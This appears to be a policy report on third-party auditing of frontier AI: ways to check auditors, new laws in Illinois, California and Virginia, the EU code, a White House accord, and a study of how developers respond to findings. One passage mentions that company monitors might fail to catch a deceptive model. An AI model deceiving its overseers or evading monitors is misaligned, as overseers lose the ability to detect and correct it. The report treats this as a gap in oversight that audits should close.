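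## Who checks auditors' work and who acts on it

As tests stop providing firm upper bounds on what models can do, audit reports rely more on expert judgement, which readers can't easily check. *Audit Cards* argues that audits work only if the evaluations behind them are rigorous and inform decisions. An audit can meet one condition without the other, as when a regulator acts on a poor audit or a company ignores a rigorous one.

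### Ways to check an auditor

Under accreditation, an outside body examines a firm's staff and methods and confirms that the firm is competent to do a defined kind of work. Registration is a lighter check, in which the firm puts its name and some details on a public list and can be removed for misconduct. Both mostly check the firm, so they provide only indirect evidence about a particular audit.

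In peer review, another firm examines a selection of an auditor's finished audits. American accounting firms that audit private companies usually undergo this every three years. In re-performance, a second team repeats some of the tests. For an AI audit, that team would need the same access and the same saved version of the model, and would preferably use a different auditing agent.

Someone who relied on a negligent audit can sometimes sue the auditor. This gives auditors a reason to be careful, but a nonprofit with 35 staff couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. An auditor that could be ruined by one lawsuit might also keep its reports vague to avoid being wrong.

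The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, combines several of these checks. It registers the firms that audit American public companies, sets standards, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. Its inspectors re-examine only some of each firm's audits. If a firm did 20 audits in a year and four were bad, an inspector who picked five at random would have a 72% chance of picking at least one of the four. There are so few frontier developers that a similar body for AI audits could re-examine every audit, if it could find the staff.

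### What exists for AI in December 2026

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An AI management system is a company's policies and procedures for AI, including rules on who assesses risks and who approves changes. An accreditation body can use ISO/IEC 42006 to check that a certifier is competent and impartial.

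A certificate of this kind is evidence that a company manages AI in an orderly way. A certifier can do this work well without ever testing a model, so the certificate is not evidence that the company's monitors would catch a deceptive model.

Audits of frontier models have no accepted standard, though there are several candidates. Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels, and the AI Evaluator Forum proposes conditions for independence. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI recommends ways to design evaluations and hopes to inform "emerging standards". The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its member companies use outside assessments. The last two documents come from a company that auditors would examine and from the industry body that represents such companies.

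Part of the difficulty is technical. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations that measure what assessors want are still notoriously hard to build, and that people disagree about the main risks. An accreditation body can't easily certify that a firm evaluates AI systems well if there is no agreement on how to evaluate them.

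An accreditation body could start with what people can already check, such as an audit firm's security, record-keeping and conflicts of interest. It could also adapt a test that medical laboratories take regularly, in which they analyse samples whose contents the organisers already know. The body would give candidate auditors several models, some with planted faults, and publish the auditors' hit and false-alarm rates. No accreditation scheme appears to do this for auditors of frontier AI yet.

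| Check | Position for AI |
|---|---|
| Accreditation | Exists for certifiers of AI management systems, but not for frontier audits |
| Registration | Compulsory in California from 2029 for some audits |
| Peer review | Voluntary |
| Re-performance | Occasional, and usually dependent on the developer's permission |
| Liability | General law, apparently untested for frontier audits |
| Overseer | None, though California has to set criteria for designating auditors by 2028 |

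### What the new laws require

Three American states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. The table also includes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Measure | Competence required of auditors | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 |
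| California SB 813 | Expertise in assessing AI risks, and staff with enough technical expertise | State to set detailed criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | A team that collectively has the knowledge and skills the audit needs | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | None, because it only orders a study | In force from 1 July 2026, with the study due on 1 November |
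| EU code of practice | Expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models | Published in July 2025; the EU could enforce the underlying law from August 2026 |

#### Illinois

Illinois requires frontier developers to have an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, notes that the frontier AI laws in California and New York have no such requirement. The Illinois duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company that first meets these thresholds after the start date has 90 days before the duty begins.

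The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks. A framework is a public document in which the developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous. Because the developer sets those thresholds, it could choose lax ones, follow them and receive a report that was both favourable and accurate.

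The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. Accounting firms are familiar with this work and have the "generally accepted auditing standards" the act calls for, but those standards won't help much in deciding whether a test for biological risk was any good. A firm can contract with technical experts to meet the competence rule, but the act doesn't specify how many it needs or what experience they must have. The audit provision also doesn't require the state to approve the auditor.

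The act gives auditors stronger access rights than most voluntary agreements do. Auditors get all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require them to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits protect secrets, but they would also make it difficult for a second team to check the audit later.

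Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. An official who sees only that copy can't easily tell whether the missing evidence supported the auditor's conclusion. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends instead that an oversight body receive the full findings and the public get a structured statement of the audit's scope, result and limitations.

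The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For the smallest companies the audit rule covers, which have $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Lawsuits may worry developers more. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court. This risk gives developers a good reason to fix faults before an auditor records them, but it may also lead them to prefer auditors who keep few records.

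#### California

California has passed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring any company to hire one. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants will submit their qualifications and their proposed tests and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing designated organizations, and these must take account of misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses.

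This is the closest any of the states has come to having an overseer. But the law doesn't tell the agency to inspect finished audits, which is how the accounting board finds bad ones. Instead, designated organisations report yearly to the agency on their methods and any relevant changes in their governance or funding. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but they help write the criteria for auditors their employers may later hire.

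Earlier drafts of the law would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that, under those drafts, if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Developers might then have looked for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. Developers therefore have less reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also less reason to hire an auditor at all.

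The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. To register, an auditor must list any certifications, describe its services in up to 500 words, and explain its procedures and the basis for any claims about their accuracy. It doesn't have to pass a test, and the state must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

The duties that follow registration are more useful. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work, and their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. They must keep the documentation behind their results for ten years, so a later investigator could reconstruct what they did. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an offender from the register after giving it a chance to respond.

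Legislators weakened one rule in the final version, which bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company only while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have stopped them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from several of the law's requirements, and complaints about them go to the state accountancy board. The board has long disciplined accountants, but it presumably has little experience judging whether someone tested a frontier model properly.

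The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 because the field lacked objective standards. Its representative told legislators that a register without clear standards would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", Citizen Portal reports. The criteria under SB 813 may eventually resolve this objection for designated organisations, but an auditor can register without being designated.

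The register may also miss much of the most important work. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were voluntary and went beyond legal compliance, so the register may not cover similar reviews.

#### Virginia and the European Union

The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) direct a legislative commission to study whether the state should develop a framework for AI verification organisations and, if it recommends one, to consider licensing. FastDemocracy (2026), a bill tracker, gives 1 July as the law's effective date. The study's budget was $25,000 (Virginia General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026), less than a tenth of what Brundage and colleagues think the most basic frontier audit would cost. The Transparency Coalition's *These three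 states laid the foundation for third-party audits* anticipates a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws.

GovAI also lists the EU code among the measures that include outside evaluation. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. In the second case, they have to account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The shortage of auditors could therefore let a developer comply without an outside evaluation.

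### The White House accord

The six companies in the White House accord have much less time. The accord dates from September 2026 and had no deadlines until 3 December. Stan lists the ones each company has now accepted:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

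The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on December 31, before anyone had examined anything. The auditor may also start a month before the standards it is supposed to apply are ready. It could usefully comment on a draft, but it would then be judging standards it had helped to write.

Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from the stricter rules Desai wants, but her criticism is easy to check against the accord and seems right.

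Desai also thinks neither technical evaluators nor assurance firms are automatically qualified to do the whole job. A joint team would make sense for most of the six companies, though the accord would also allow either kind of firm to work alone.

The industry may also create its own standards body. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea comes from an essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He proposes modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could give auditors shared tests fairly quickly, but without similar supervision, developers would have a lot of influence over the tests they had to pass.

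### What companies do with the findings

The best evidence on whether anyone acts on outside evaluations is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, also led the 2024 paper that argued for giving auditors deeper access.

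The researchers then looked for findings that a developer ought to care about. Each had to be adverse, rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own published frameworks. This left 211 findings, which the researchers call trackable.

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
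| Trackable | 211 |
| Met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, had a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |
| Of those 179, had no such response | 154 (86.0%) |

A company counted as responding only if it publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed the problem would be among the 154. A company that published a fix without crediting the evaluator, or publicly explained why it thought the finding was wrong, would apparently be among them too.

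The 86% may therefore include findings that companies acted on without saying so. Depending on how many undocumented cases were silent fixes, companies acted on anywhere from 25 of the 179 findings (14%) to all of them, and the study can't narrow that range. Companies sometimes have good reasons not to describe a fix, since a detailed account can show attackers where to look. The sample may also make companies seem less responsive than they are, because it includes only published findings and leaves out faults that an evaluator reported privately and the developer fixed before release.

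Even if companies usually act on serious findings, outsiders can rarely confirm it. For example, a customer who reads that a model helped testers plan an attack cannot easily find out whether the current version would still do this.

The study provides evidence about the consequences of evaluations but very little about their quality. The researchers classified findings by the risk they described and did not repeat the tests to check whether the findings were correct. Some of the 154 may have been mistaken, in which case the company was right to do nothing. A documented response doesn't prove an evaluation was good either, because a company may make an easy change to avoid bad publicity. To measure quality, someone would have to repeat a sample of the evaluations or test the evaluators on models with known faults.

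Governments did not often step in where companies were silent. The researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 trackable findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### Requiring an answer

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends borrowing their formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up. For example, when the US National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has to reply in writing within 90 days. The Secretary can refuse the recommendation, but the Board and the public then know about the refusal.

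An AI auditor could number its findings and give the developer a deadline to accept or dispute each one. The auditor would retest any repair, using new examples in case the developer had blocked only the reported ones, and publish the outcome. An entry such as "Finding 7: accepted, repaired, retested on 4 March" would not help an attacker much. With enough of these entries, researchers could sort the Belfer study's 154 unknown cases into repairs, disputes and refusals.

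Illinois's act requires auditors to explain any material deviation from its rules and allows them to recommend improvements. The developer must publish a summary, but the audit provision doesn't require the developer to respond to the recommendations. The next audit may not happen for a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.
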